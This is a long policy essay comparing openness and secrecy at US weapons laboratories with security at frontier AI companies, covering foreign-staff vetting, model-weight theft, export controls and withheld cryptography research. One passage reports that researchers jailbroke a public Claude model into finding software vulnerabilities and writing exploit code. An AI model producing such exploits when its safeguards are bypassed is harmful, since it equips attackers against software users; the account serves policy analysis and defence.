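2. It has direct military uses, or it has both civilian and military uses and involves production techniques.
3. The Soviet Union would gain a significant military benefit from it in the near term.
4. The United States is the only source, or the other sources are friendly countries with equally secure controls.

Research on monoclonal antibodies was moving fast but failed the panel's test because it offered no military advantage. Aerodynamic design had obvious military uses, but the field was too mature to pass. The panel's main example of a field that might pass was one part of microelectronics.

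Government-funded work that passed all four tests might need to be classified. If it did not need to be, it fell into a small "gray area", where a research contract could bar citizens of named countries from the project and give the government 60 days to comment on a manuscript. The government could not order changes, but it could still classify work it had funded. The panel also wanted the government to regularly count these restrictions.

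The tests are hard to pass. Inertial confinement fusion was on the Department of Energy's list of sensitive subjects in the 1990s, but it would probably have failed the fourth test because laboratories around the world were publishing on it. However, the panel designed the tests for universities, which had never had broad controls on access. Extra restrictions would disrupt a national laboratory less because it already has fences and badges.

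President Reagan turned part of this advice into policy in September 1985. The White House's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), usually called NSDD-189, covers federally funded "fundamental research" at universities and laboratories. It defines this as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly, as opposed to proprietary research or industrial design and production. Under the policy, these results should remain unrestricted as far as possible. If national security requires control, the government should classify the work, and each agency should decide whether to do so before it awards funding.

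The directive was simpler than the Corson report because it had no gray area. But it allowed other restrictions "as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes". *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, warned at the time that the directive and its cover memorandum contained a loophole. Congress can extend controls by law. For example, it moved all satellites, including research satellites and their data, out of the Commerce Department's control, according to COGR, an association of research universities. The government reaffirmed the directive in 2001 and 2010, according to *Fundamental Research Security* (2019), a study by JASON, a group of independent scientists who advise the government.

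### High fences and small islands

In 1999 a National Academies committee applied the same idea to the weapons laboratories, advising the department to build "high fences around narrow areas". The committee argued that foreign spies mainly want detailed weapon designs and the know-how to make them, and that neither overlaps with the research that needs to be open. It pointed out that microelectronics companies discuss the properties of materials with outside scientists but keep the design and manufacture of particular devices secret.

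The comparison shows that an organisation can do both open and secret work. But misjudging what to keep secret is more serious for a weapons laboratory, which may help another country build a warhead, than for a company, which loses money. Open and secret work are also harder to separate than the committee suggested. Weapons scientists adapt open computer codes for classified work, so the same subject can include both.

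John Hamre led the next major review, the Commission on Science and Security. Energy Secretary Bill Richardson set it up in October 2000, after the loss of the hard drives at Los Alamos, and it reported in May 2002. Its 19 members came from science, defence, intelligence, law enforcement and universities. They examined all the department's laboratories because the new security measures had been extended to places with no secrets to protect. UPI (2002) reported that after the Wen Ho Lee case, foreign scientists could not continue even unclassified research at open laboratories such as Fermilab.

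Hamre explained the commission's thinking in *Science and Security at Risk*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. He described the department's secrets as a few sensitive "islands" in an "ocean" of unclassified science, and thought that trying to guard everything would leave the secrets poorly protected. He also thought trust had broken down. Security staff believed that scientists did not take threats seriously and would protect secrets only under detailed rules, while scientists believed that the rules existed mainly to demonstrate compliance. In his view, the government should give clearances only to scientists it trusts, and then keep trusting them, with selective checks.

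The commission wanted each laboratory director to be both chief scientist and chief security officer, with strict accountability for both jobs. Scientists and security staff would develop policy together on a new council. Officials would weigh the security gained by spending more on a precaution against the harm to research.

The department said it had begun to carry out 39 of the 45 recommendations, according to AIP's *Recommendations For Improving Security at DOE Labs* (2002), but "begun" could cover anything from holding a first meeting to completing a reform. In *A Report of The Commission on Science and Security*, the commission's director, Witkowsky, thought it was too early to measure results. Some later decisions followed the commission's advice, such as the cut in polygraph testing in 2006, but others went against it. The commission wanted laboratory directors to use their own judgement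 about screening foreign visitors in advance for unclassified work, but the order of March 2026 requires a completed check for more of these visitors.

### What the compromise needs

The laboratories need a boundary clear enough that two people would usually put the same document on the same side. In the 1980s they had no such boundary for sensitive unclassified subjects, and staff missed nearly all the visits that auditors considered sensitive.

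Staff also have to know where the boundary is. The National Academies' committee wanted senior scientific managers to define which conversations with foreigners were acceptable and make sure everyone understood the limits. It thought detailed rules could not replace alert, well-informed staff. But scientists depend on counterintelligence officers to explain the threat. In 2002 those officers reported to two chiefs, one for the department and one for its nuclear weapons agency, which made it harder to share what they knew.

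Protection has to match the risk. The committee saw no reason to impose military security on Fermilab, and at the weapons laboratories it wanted the strongest measures only where staff did classified work. This approach requires ranking what most needs protecting. The department had adopted the language of graded security before it could apply it consistently. The Commission on Science and Security found that it had no system for making such rankings across its sites, and therefore no underlying rationale for its total spending on security.

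### Do NASA and DARPA show that it works?

The Rudman panel's comparison with NASA and DARPA is weak evidence that good science and good security can go together. Neither agency designs warheads, and the panel credited both with "a respectable record of security" but gave no inspection results or incident counts for either (President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, 1999).

The panel's discussion of what makes an agency run well weakens the comparison. The panel praises NASA for its leadership, clear mission and constant emphasis on safety, but its example of good security is the National Reconnaissance Office, which manages US spy satellites. According to the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, the office's director and the managers below him answer for any security breach. Security officials take part in decisions at every level, and most security costs are part of each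 satellite programme's budget. Contractors that fall short can lose their performance fees. A senior CIA official told the panel this was the best security system in the government.

The satellite office is good evidence for making managers responsible for security, but it offers little evidence about protecting secrets alongside open science, because most of its work is secret. DARPA is also a poor comparison because it funds research that other organisations carry out, so a leak might show up in the record of a university or company instead of its own.

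Sidney Drell, the physicist on Rudman's panel, told senators that science and security were "not an either/or proposition", according to AIP's *Science and Security at the Weapons Labs* (1999). He argued that countries that supported free inquiry had done better than those that isolated their scientists. That is a good reason for a country to have open science, but it doesn't show that open science and weapons work belong in the same laboratory.

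### Leaks across the boundary and pieces that add up

One objection is that staff carry secrets out of the restricted areas, on purpose or by mistake, as Wen Ho Lee and Peter Lee did. Around the time Congress created the Department of Energy in 1977, classified documents on the most advanced nuclear weapons were on publicly accessible library shelves at Los Alamos.

All these failures involved information that was already supposed to be protected, so they are a reason to strengthen that protection. Tighter rules on unclassified research would not have prevented them. Rudman's panel wanted "effective gates" between weapons research and other research, according to the Arms Control Association's reprint of the panel's findings, *Science at Its Best, Security at Its Worst*. Separate computer networks are one such gate, but conversation is much harder to control because the same scientist may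 discuss open research in the morning and do classified work in the afternoon.

An adversary can also assemble a secret from pieces that are harmless on their own. Rudman's panel thought Chinese intelligence officers were very good at drawing out information through questions that seemed innocent. The National Academies panel under Corson had similarly recognised that once the United States had used the atomic bomb, trained scientists could make informed guesses about its nature from known theory, even without help from spies.

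Corson's panel replied that building a weapon is much harder than understanding the theory, so the government should protect the practical steps and accept that others will eventually discover the rest. The panel found no serious loss through open science, but this supports its argument only a little, because if a foreign programme put together 50 small facts from 50 conversations, investigators would struggle to trace the result to any of them.

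Hamre's commission offered the more practical answer of looking for patterns in who was collecting the pieces. In his article, Hamre complained that the department analysed its data only after an incident, although the laboratories routinely recorded information about visiting researchers. An analyst who compared those records might notice that visitors from one institute kept asking several laboratories about the same material. Comparing records would restrict research less than labelling every small fact as sensitive, but it would miss contacts that leave no record, such as a conversation at a conference that the scientist didn't report.

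### How the controls on unclassified research grew

The hardest objection to the compromise is that much valuable new technology is unclassified. The government has responded by adding controls that fall between secrecy and openness, and it has had trouble keeping them narrow since at least 1982. Corson's panel found that the list of militarily critical technologies, which officials used for export controls, ran to about 700 pages. Part of it was classified, so some of the people who had to follow it could not read it. The panel called for cutting the list drastically.

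In 1999 the department revised its rules on "sensitive but unclassified" subjects, including the release of technical data in conversations with foreigners. The National Academies' committee thought the rules were ambiguous and affected discussions that had little to do with security. Three years later Hamre reported that the category had no usable definition and that nobody agreed on how to control the information or how much it mattered. Laboratories had invented their own labels. The criteria for deemed exports were broad enough to cover almost any promising technology, and staff were cutting back on international work for fear of breaking the law.

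The commission wanted the department to abolish the label. It said that information needing protection should be classified or placed under clearly defined controls with a basis in law. The department would review other unclassified information to decide whether it belonged in a single category, "official use only". The commission also asked the president to reissue NSDD-189.

Controls on unclassified research nevertheless increased across the government after the September 2001 terrorist attacks, according to the Congressional Research Service's *"Sensitive But Unclassified" Information and Other Controls* (2006). In 2010 President Obama ordered agencies to replace their separate labels with one system, called Controlled Unclassified Information. His order, quoted in JASON's *Safeguarding the Research Enterprise* (2024), called the existing arrangements an "inefficient, confusing patchwork".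 A common label makes the rules more consistent but doesn't limit how much information agencies put under them.

The next restriction, from June 2019, barred Department of Energy employees and contractors from joining recruitment programmes sponsored by governments the department considered a risk. Sobczak (2019), in *With eye on China, DOE curbs foreign talent recruitment*, reported that the department's intelligence chief would decide which programmes the ban covered. Staff had 30 days to report any involvement, and those who hid it could lose their jobs. The rule applied at all 17 laboratories, including those with no classified work.

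This is broader than the "islands" approach, but the burden on most scientists is small because they can still publish, travel and work with foreign colleagues. It also addresses a weakness, since a scientist with a second paid commitment in China may have reason to take know-how there. Critics feared it would encourage racial profiling of Chinese American scientists and discourage legitimate cooperation. The harm it does depends largely on whether officials investigate undisclosed contracts or treat every contact with China as suspicious.

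The department then went back to restricting subjects, through its Science and Technology Risk Matrix.

### Can a middle category stay narrow?

In a 2019 study for NSF, JASON advised against new categories of Controlled Unclassified Information for fundamental research. The system suits health records, student records and export-controlled data, which universities already know how to handle, but JASON thought it was a poor fit for whole areas of basic science. After reviewing classified and public evidence, JASON agreed that the Chinese government's conduct had caused real problems, including undisclosed commitments and one-sided collaborations, but found their scale "poorly defined". It wanted universities and NSF to treat failure to disclose such commitments as a presumed breach of research integrity, with consequences like those for scientific misconduct.

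By 2024 JASON was more worried about China. It warned that China's efforts to direct basic research towards military needs, and its limits on information leaving the country, might severely reduce the benefits of working with Chinese institutions. In 1982, by contrast, US policy was to help China advance its industrial technology, and Corson's panel noted a general belief that China had little capacity to put that technology to military use. Security by accomplishment is a riskier strategy against a rival that can quickly turn new science into weapons. JASON still judged the principles of NSDD-189 valid.

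JASON's main advice in 2024 was to judge projects instead of fields, because two projects in the same subfield can carry very different risks. The researcher and an NSF official would assess each proposal before expert reviewers saw it. They would ask how sensitive the possible applications were, how close the work was to practical use, and whether success would affect national security directly and predictably. If the project was sensitive, NSF and the researcher's institution would agree on precautions in proportion to the risk. Axios' *A new world for science research security* (2024) reported that JASON called labelling broad fields as sensitive "problematic".

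In the report accompanying the fiscal 2023 spending law, Congress told NSF to compile a list of all the open research capabilities it funded that were known or suspected to affect foreign military operations. NSF (2024), however, said in a presentation to universities that it had based its process on JASON's project-by-project approach.

This approach should leave more harmless research open than a list of restricted fields would, but it relies on researchers to say when their own projects are sensitive, and those who want to publish freely have little incentive to do so. Hosts likewise have little incentive to call a visit sensitive. JASON suggested consulting the Energy and Defense departments, which would help if they had enough experts to answer quickly.

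Officials have the opposite incentive when they write a list. They may be blamed for leaving out a technology that later leaks, while an unnecessary restriction mostly harms scientists. Hamre saw officials adopt poor security measures in haste because they feared criticism for doing nothing. That makes the Corson panel's safeguards valuable. A technology had to meet every criterion before it could be restricted, and Congress would have learned from a regular count whether the gray area was growing.

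The department could apply similar safeguards to the matrix by publishing the number of applications it affects each year and removing fields in which other countries have caught up. It can't rely on JASON's 2024 advice to decide what belongs on the matrix, because that study covered military risks and the matrix protects research for economic and competitive reasons. The laboratories also couldn't simply copy NSF's process. NSF can examine a project when a researcher applies for money or reports on progress, but much laboratory work continues for years under a general operating contract, and a harmless project may become sensitive long after its foreign staff have joined.

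## How far do AI companies face the same limits?

The companies that build the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, also employ many foreign researchers and run their own security. Their most valuable secrets include model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies the weights has the model. But the US government doesn't own these companies' sites or pay them to run a laboratory, so it has fewer ways to make them protect their secrets than it has at Los Alamos.

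### Foreign staff with access to the secrets

Roughly 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States had been born or educated abroad as of July 2023, according to a Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimate cited in Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*. Just Security also reports that 38 percent of researchers who published at leading AI conferences in 2024 earned their first degree in China, up from 29 percent five years earlier.

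The 70 percent figure overstates how many people a nationality rule would affect, because it includes naturalised citizens, green card holders and Americans who studied abroad. But the companies are more exposed than the weapons laboratories in one respect, because some of their foreign employees use unreleased models or handle the weights, whereas foreign nationals at Los Alamos have no authorised access to classified work.

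Early in 2026 a jury convicted a Chinese national, a former Google engineer, of stealing proprietary information about the company's AI development. The Justice Department said Chinese policies to encourage a domestic AI industry had motivated him. Nobody has publicly proved a comparable theft by a foreign visitor to the weapons laboratories, so people who want to exclude foreign nationals have a better example at AI companies than at the laboratories. But one conviction can't show how common such thefts are.

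Two Republican senators, Jim Banks and Chuck Grassley, cited the case on 29 April 2026 in letters to Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines Lab and xAI. Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector* (2026) gives the standard text of the letters. The senators asked each company how many Chinese nationals it employed, how many of them could access the model weights, and which jobs it closed to them. They also asked whether the company would tell the government if it suspected a theft.

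The letters requested answers by 26 May, although Axios' *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards* gave 20 May. Figures for individual companies were still not public when Just Security discussed the subject after the deadline. The answers would be valuable because the number of people who can copy the weights is a better measure of the risk than the nationality of the whole staff.

The senators also warned that Chinese intelligence targets ethnic Chinese people abroad and pressures those with family or money in China. The argument for barring Chinese nationals from the national laboratories is similar, and both arguments apply to people whom a citizenship rule would miss, such as Americans with parents in China.

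### The directive of 12 June 2026

The Commerce Department soon tried a nationality rule on one company, Anthropic, which had released two versions of the same underlying model on 9 June 2026. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, a defensive cybersecurity programme.

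Researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak, a way round Fable's safeguards, and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. It also wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. The government learned of their report and acted within three days of the release.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic on 12 June. It required the company to get a licence before providing either model to any foreign destination or to any "foreign person", wherever located, according to News Times (2026). The letter was an "is informed" notice, which the government uses to tell one company privately that it needs a licence for something it could previously export without one.

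The letter also covered deemed exports, which are releases of controlled technology to foreign nationals inside the United States, so it applied to foreign staff in Anthropic's own offices. The department treated use of the models as a release. Anthropic therefore needed a licence before a French or Indian engineer without a green card could use a model that the engineer might have helped to build.

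Anthropic could find out which of its employees were foreign nationals, but it had no reliable way to check customers' nationality as they logged in. The order took effect immediately, so the company switched both models off for everyone, Americans included. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the order a misunderstanding and argued that one narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people.

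Red teams at the National Security Agency (NSA) also lost access to Mythos because their permission came through Project Glasswing, according to a post from The Economist that Defense One (2026) reported. The NSA breaks foreign codes and protects US government networks, and its red teams test systems by attacking them.

Anthropic and the Trump administration disagreed about the danger. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes tests in which several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities and every model tested, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could write the same exploit. An administration official blamed the company's "recklessness" in handling the problem, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

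Anthropic had an interest in playing down the jailbreak, but the letter contained no specific evidence for the company to answer. On 18 June four House members, two from each party, wrote to the department to ask whether other available models had the same capability and whether it had tested them all against the same standard (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told Congress in July that the decision was based on an evaluation of the risks, S&P Global (2026) reported. He also said the State, Defense and Energy departments had not needed to approve the letter, because they review ordinary licence applications but not notices of this kind. That let Commerce act quickly, but nobody in those departments had to consider how a worldwide shutdown would affect American users.

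The restrictions ended in stages. On 26 June a letter from Lutnick let approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 without a licence. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he reserved the right to change the list of organisations at any time and left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place. Read literally, the letter let Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos 5 without a licence but still required one for Fable 5, the version with more safeguards.

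Anthropic meanwhile trained a new classifier, an automated filter that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time. The filter also blocks harmless programming requests more often. On 30 June the department withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and public access returned the next day. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that the models had been offline for 18 days.

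### What the directive shows about nationality rules

A national laboratory can apply a nationality rule because it approves each foreign user in advance. A company that sells access to the public has no system for doing this, so a rule barring foreigners ended up barring all users.

The rule also had little to do with the problem. An American criminal could use the jailbreak as easily as a foreign spy, and the new filter applies equally to both. The rule was based on nationality because export law gave Commerce a power it could use within days.

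The order was also much broader than the ban at the weapons laboratories, because it covered foreigners from every country instead of four. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, pointed out that it would bar British users while the administration favoured selling advanced AI chips to China. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports the AI critic Gary Marcus's prediction that the order would persuade many Chinese-born researchers at American companies to go home. Eighteen days is too short to test that, and the researchers' decisions will depend partly on whether they expect another order.

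Their worry is reasonable. According to a report in The Information, cited by Just Security, administration officials had earlier considered barring foreign employees from the most advanced models, but industry objections kept the idea out of an executive order on AI signed on 2 June.

The legal basis for the directive was uncertain as well. The Commerce Department cited its power to set interim controls on emerging technology and a rule against exports that help military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) found no precedent for using these grounds against every foreign person. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that using software over the internet is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. A bill before Congress would give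 the department power over such remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors thought the department lacked it.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* distinguishes customers from staff. A customer sends a question and gets an answer without seeing the weights or the code, so calling this a release of the technology is "a considerable stretch". An employee who works directly with the weights probably receives the technology. The deemed-export rule therefore fits the people who could steal a model better than the millions who only use it.

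The department might reply that a model's answers can reveal its abilities. In distillation, a rival asks a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused foreign companies of doing this. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada filed a lawsuit on 23 June that could have tested the department's argument, but the department withdrew the licence requirement a week later, so a court may never rule on that argument.

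### Vetting people according to what they can reach

Defence contractors, chip makers and universities have long used technology control plans so that they can employ foreign nationals around export-controlled technology. These written plans specify which staff may access the technology and how the organisation enforces those limits. The Commerce Department looks for six elements: management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation.

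Just Security proposes that AI companies adapt these plans and scale vetting to the harm an employee could do.

| What the employee can do | Proposed vetting |
|---|---|
| Ordinary work, with no access to sensitive material | A check of immigration status and of government lists of restricted people |
| Query unreleased models, or test whether they help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | A review of travel, continuing contacts and business or financial ties in certain countries |
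| Move raw weights or disable a model's safeguards | A detailed questionnaire and continuing checks, using criteria adapted from those for government security clearances |

A defence contractor can log who opened a controlled file, but an AI company also has models that can generate controlled information that no file contained. The proposal is therefore to log what employees ask the internal models and what the models answer. Those records would help investigators after a leak and might deter some employees from causing one.

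Unlike a ban on nationalities, this approach focuses effort where a spy could do the most damage, and it applies to American employees too. It also limits the most intrusive screening to a small group, so fewer innocent people come under suspicion. But the company has to decide who belongs in each group. Managers who want a project to move quickly will be tempted to put its staff in a group with lighter screening, much as hosts at the laboratories had reasons to describe a visit as non-sensitive.

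California law makes the strictest vetting harder. An employer there that commissions an investigative report on a worker from an outside firm must tell the worker the nature and scope of the inquiry, get written permission and let the worker ask for a copy. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that these rules can prevent checks for foreign influence, because a company shouldn't show a counterintelligence assessment to the person it concerns.

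Federal agencies could do the sensitive part of the check, keep the evidence and give the company only a recommendation. Congress could also override the state's procedures for a few defined jobs. Either change would weaken a protection against mistaken assessments. An engineer who lost a job because of a mistaken report about a cousin in Shanghai could not correct it unless the government offered a way to appeal.

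Federal export rules create another obstacle, especially for Chinese nationals. Suppose a Chinese engineer without a green card wants to test whether an unreleased model can help someone build a weapon. If the work involves technology that requires a Commerce Department licence, the company must apply for an individual licence for that engineer and keep the engineer away from the work until it gets an answer. If the model produces information covered by the separate rules on military technology, the company can't realistically get a licence, because government policy is to deny them for Chinese nationals.

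The company can't always predict which kind of answer the model will give, so Just Security suggests keeping such employees off tests designed to draw out weapons information while letting them use the models for other work. This would bar people from those tests by nationality, within a system meant to judge individuals. But it would exclude far fewer people than a ban on using advanced models, which could end an engineer's career at the company.

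### The cryptography findings

Most of the laboratories' research is open, and the law determines which parts of the rest are classified. AI companies also publish some of their research, but largely decide for themselves what to release. In one week at the turn of December 2026, Anthropic announced one result about encryption and withheld another.

On 30 November the company said that unreleased models had found a theoretical attack on post-quantum cryptography, the newer encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. Independent cryptographers said the attack wasn't practical, according to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026). The findings the company withheld concerned older encryption that protects much of the internet.

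Officials had known about this second line of work for months. VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics that could help unlock encryption. The companies had not broken it but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the work.

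The New York Times reported that the NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and to confine any further work to a small team that coordinates closely with the agency (summarised in Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). VandeHei found it unclear whether all the companies had complied.

On 2 December the agency publicly urged a faster move to post-quantum encryption. Three days later OpenAI and Anthropic issued a joint statement (quoted in Ma, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*). They confirmed that they had separately found weaknesses in some widely used cryptography while testing unreleased models, and said these posed no immediate threat to the public. They had restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and decided not to publish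 their methods. They announced no pause, and planned to move their systems to the new encryption by mid-2027.

Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer at MIT, had argued the day before for careful disclosure but against slowing the research. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that attempts to break encryption make it stronger, and that nobody can assume discoveries will stay in one country or a few companies. *Goldwasser Urges Faster Post-Quantum Preparation as AI Advances* (EconoTimes, 2026) adds that she did not think the findings showed that current encryption was failing.

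The Corson panel's four tests from 1982 help resolve this disagreement. The research passes three of them, because it is moving fast, has obvious intelligence uses and could help an adversary soon. It may fail the fourth, which is whether an adversary could get the technology elsewhere. The companies said that "American labs are not the only research labs". A long pause would mostly delay American defenders if Chinese researchers are close to the same discoveries, but secrecy is more useful if they are years behind.

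Withholding the methods for a while is easier to defend than stopping the research. The findings become less dangerous as banks and governments replace the old encryption, whereas a warhead design can stay useful for decades. Some danger remains, because a spy who has stored old encrypted messages could still read them later. But the delay has a clear purpose, and officials can estimate when to end it.

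The episode also shows how much the government relied on the companies' cooperation. They brought the findings to officials and consulted them on "what to disclose and when". The NSA asked for a pause, and the public record doesn't show that it could have ordered one, whereas the department could have classified work it was paying for at a laboratory.

### What can the government make a company do?

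The laboratories have often resisted security rules, but the Department of Energy can at least put those rules into their contracts. The government has much less power to impose such rules on an AI company.

| | National laboratory | AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Site | The government owns it | Private companies own the offices and data centres |
| People with access to the main secrets | They need a federal security clearance | The company vets them, with federal help if it wants it |
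| Security rules | The contract makes department orders binding | Company policy, export rules and voluntary commitments |
| Financial pressure | Lower fees and fines for poor security | Loss of government business |
| Severe measure | Replacing the contractor | Restricting who may use a model |

An export licence controls whom a company may give its technology to. It can't make the company install better locks, check its engineers or disable unused computer ports. The June directive kept foreign customers away from two models but didn't make the weights harder to steal. Reddie (2026) notes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that export controls were designed for things that cross a border, while the weights of American companies' models usually stay in the United States and people abroad use them over the internet.

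President Trump's June 2026 memorandum on AI in national security, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), deals with theft more directly. It gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies 120 days to form partnerships with "willing" companies to secure the most advanced technology. Companies can decline the help, but if they accept, the agencies may share intelligence about threats, help vet staff, stage joint attacks to test defences and improve the security of data centres.

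The memorandum also tells agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. But those policies mainly concern the systems the government uses. They require, for example, that no supplier be able to switch off an AI system that soldiers depend on. They don't set a standard for protecting the weights of models that a company offers to the public.

Losing government business may not worry a successful company much. In February 2026 Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after it refused contract terms allowing any lawful use, and in March the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk. Even so, by June investors valued it at $965 billion, according to Kahn. By contrast, the consortium that ran Los Alamos from 2006 depended on the government for its whole fee.

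The government depends on the companies as well. Vinh Nguyen, the NSA's former chief responsible AI officer, wrote for the Council on Foreign Relations that the United States is among the largest customers of a technology that it "did not design, cannot replicate, and cannot easily walk away from". Officials who punish a supplier they need can lose its technology, as happened on a small scale when the NSA's own testers lost access to Mythos.

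Voluntary commitments fill part of the gap. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, agreed under the White House Accord of September 2026 to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. During the cryptography dispute, Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, reminded the companies that they had promised in the accord to act responsibly. An auditor could find a security weakness before someone exploits it, which an export licence can't do. But the accord has no equivalent of the fines in a laboratory's contract.

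Companies face some pressure to take part in the voluntary system. The executive order of 2 June invites developers to show the government new models up to 30 days before release. When a congressman asked how officials would get the next company to come forward, Kessler said companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's distribution.

Two weeks after the directive, OpenAI agreed to the Trump administration's request to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of approved partners at first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the government had asked for such a limit in advance. VandeHei later reported that the administration had privately rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, and compared the arrangement to a "secret regulatory regime".

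So the government can have more influence over a release than its written powers suggest. But companies can't plan around private requests, and outsiders can't judge whether officials treat competitors equally. Anthropic has said that the government should be able to block unsafe models under a transparent process set by law. Anthropic had reason to prefer that, having just lost two products for 18 days, but the four House members raised similar concerns about the missing standards.

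### Would government-grade security work?

The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold wants the government to take much more control. In *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (Arnold, 2025), he compares advanced AI companies to private nuclear facilities and argues that commercial firms can't defend themselves against a state's intelligence services. He cites a report by the consultancy Gladstone AI describing attacks that could paralyse a data centre for less than $20,000.

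Under his plan, low-risk models would remain unregulated. Developers of intermediate models would have to disclose safety evaluations and protect their weights and new algorithms under state-enforced secrecy. For the riskiest models, the government would audit the data centres, classify the models and the methods of building them, and vet and clear the staff. A task force of company executives, computer scientists and security officials would set the boundaries between these categories, using criteria such as a model's ability to plan and act on its own.

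Companies and their allies reply that they already have good reasons to protect their products, and that the United States will stay ahead by innovating quickly while export controls slow China down. Companies do have some reason to protect their models, since they lose money if a rival steals one. But a company doesn't bear all the harm if a foreign army uses its model, so it will probably spend less on security than the country would want.

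Staffing is a harder problem for Arnold's plan. Nearly all people with US security clearances are American citizens. If everyone working on a high-risk model needed a clearance, the companies would lose many of the foreign researchers who helped build their lead. Requiring clearances only for people who can move the weights would make that loss much smaller, but other researchers would still know valuable methods.

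Arnold points out that secure data centres take years to build while models improve within months. Clearances can also be slow, and Livermore lost a recruit to an internet company because of the delay. An AI researcher would have even better offers. The government would need to vet people much faster before it could require clearances without stopping work.

The laboratories' own history is another reason for caution. Los Alamos had cleared staff, classified documents and federal inspectors in the 1990s, yet it left known faults unrepaired for years. Audits of an AI company could still help, but only if someone had both the power and the will to act on the results. This is an argument for attaching consequences to auditors' findings.

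A laboratory-style contract would go further than Arnold's plan. The government would pay for a model, own it and hire a company to run the work under federal security rules. It could then control access and reduce the contractor's fee for failures. But it would have to pay for computing that private investors now finance, and a company would have little reason to put its best commercial model under such terms.

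The government could more easily use this arrangement for a small amount of work. NSPM-11 calls for plans for high-security computing facilities and a range for testing AI in national security uses. Companies could bring a model there for the most dangerous evaluations, so that the results never entered their ordinary networks. Companies already bring their technology to the national laboratories through the Genesis Mission, whose partners had provided $2.5 billion worth of AI tools and computing by November 2026, according to the Department of Energy's *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026).

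### Where the comparison fails

Senators Banks and Grassley pointed out in their letters that someone who steals a warhead design still needs plutonium, specialised factories and people who know how to use them, while stolen model weights are a finished product that runs on ordinary AI chips. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, would take up a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. The Corson panel thought the hands-on skill of making something was the hardest part to steal, but a thief who has the weights doesn't need most of that skill.

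A stolen model also loses its value faster than a stolen weapon design. A better model may appear within months, while the weapons laboratories still protect designs from decades ago. So although an AI company needs to be very good at stopping even one copy from getting out, it may not need to keep each model secret for long. Its training methods could stay valuable for longer, since a rival can use them to build the next model.

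The law classifies nuclear weapons data automatically, but few of an AI company's secrets are classified. They are usually trade secrets, and the company chooses how many employees may see them. It can also choose to publish its models' weights, as some developers already do. A model can't be recalled through export controls once people around the world have downloaded it.

Competition makes security even harder for AI companies. Unlike Los Alamos, an AI company earns its money by letting as many customers as possible use its models, and a patient rival can learn from the models' answers. A company that spends six months improving its security may fall behind one that doesn't. Companies may also hesitate to report a theft for fear of alarming customers and investors, which is probably why the senators asked about notification.

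The government also cannot replace the management of an AI company the way it replaced the University of California at Los Alamos. It owned that laboratory, so it retained the laboratory's secrets when the contractor changed. If the government stopped working with Anthropic or OpenAI, the company would keep its model weights.
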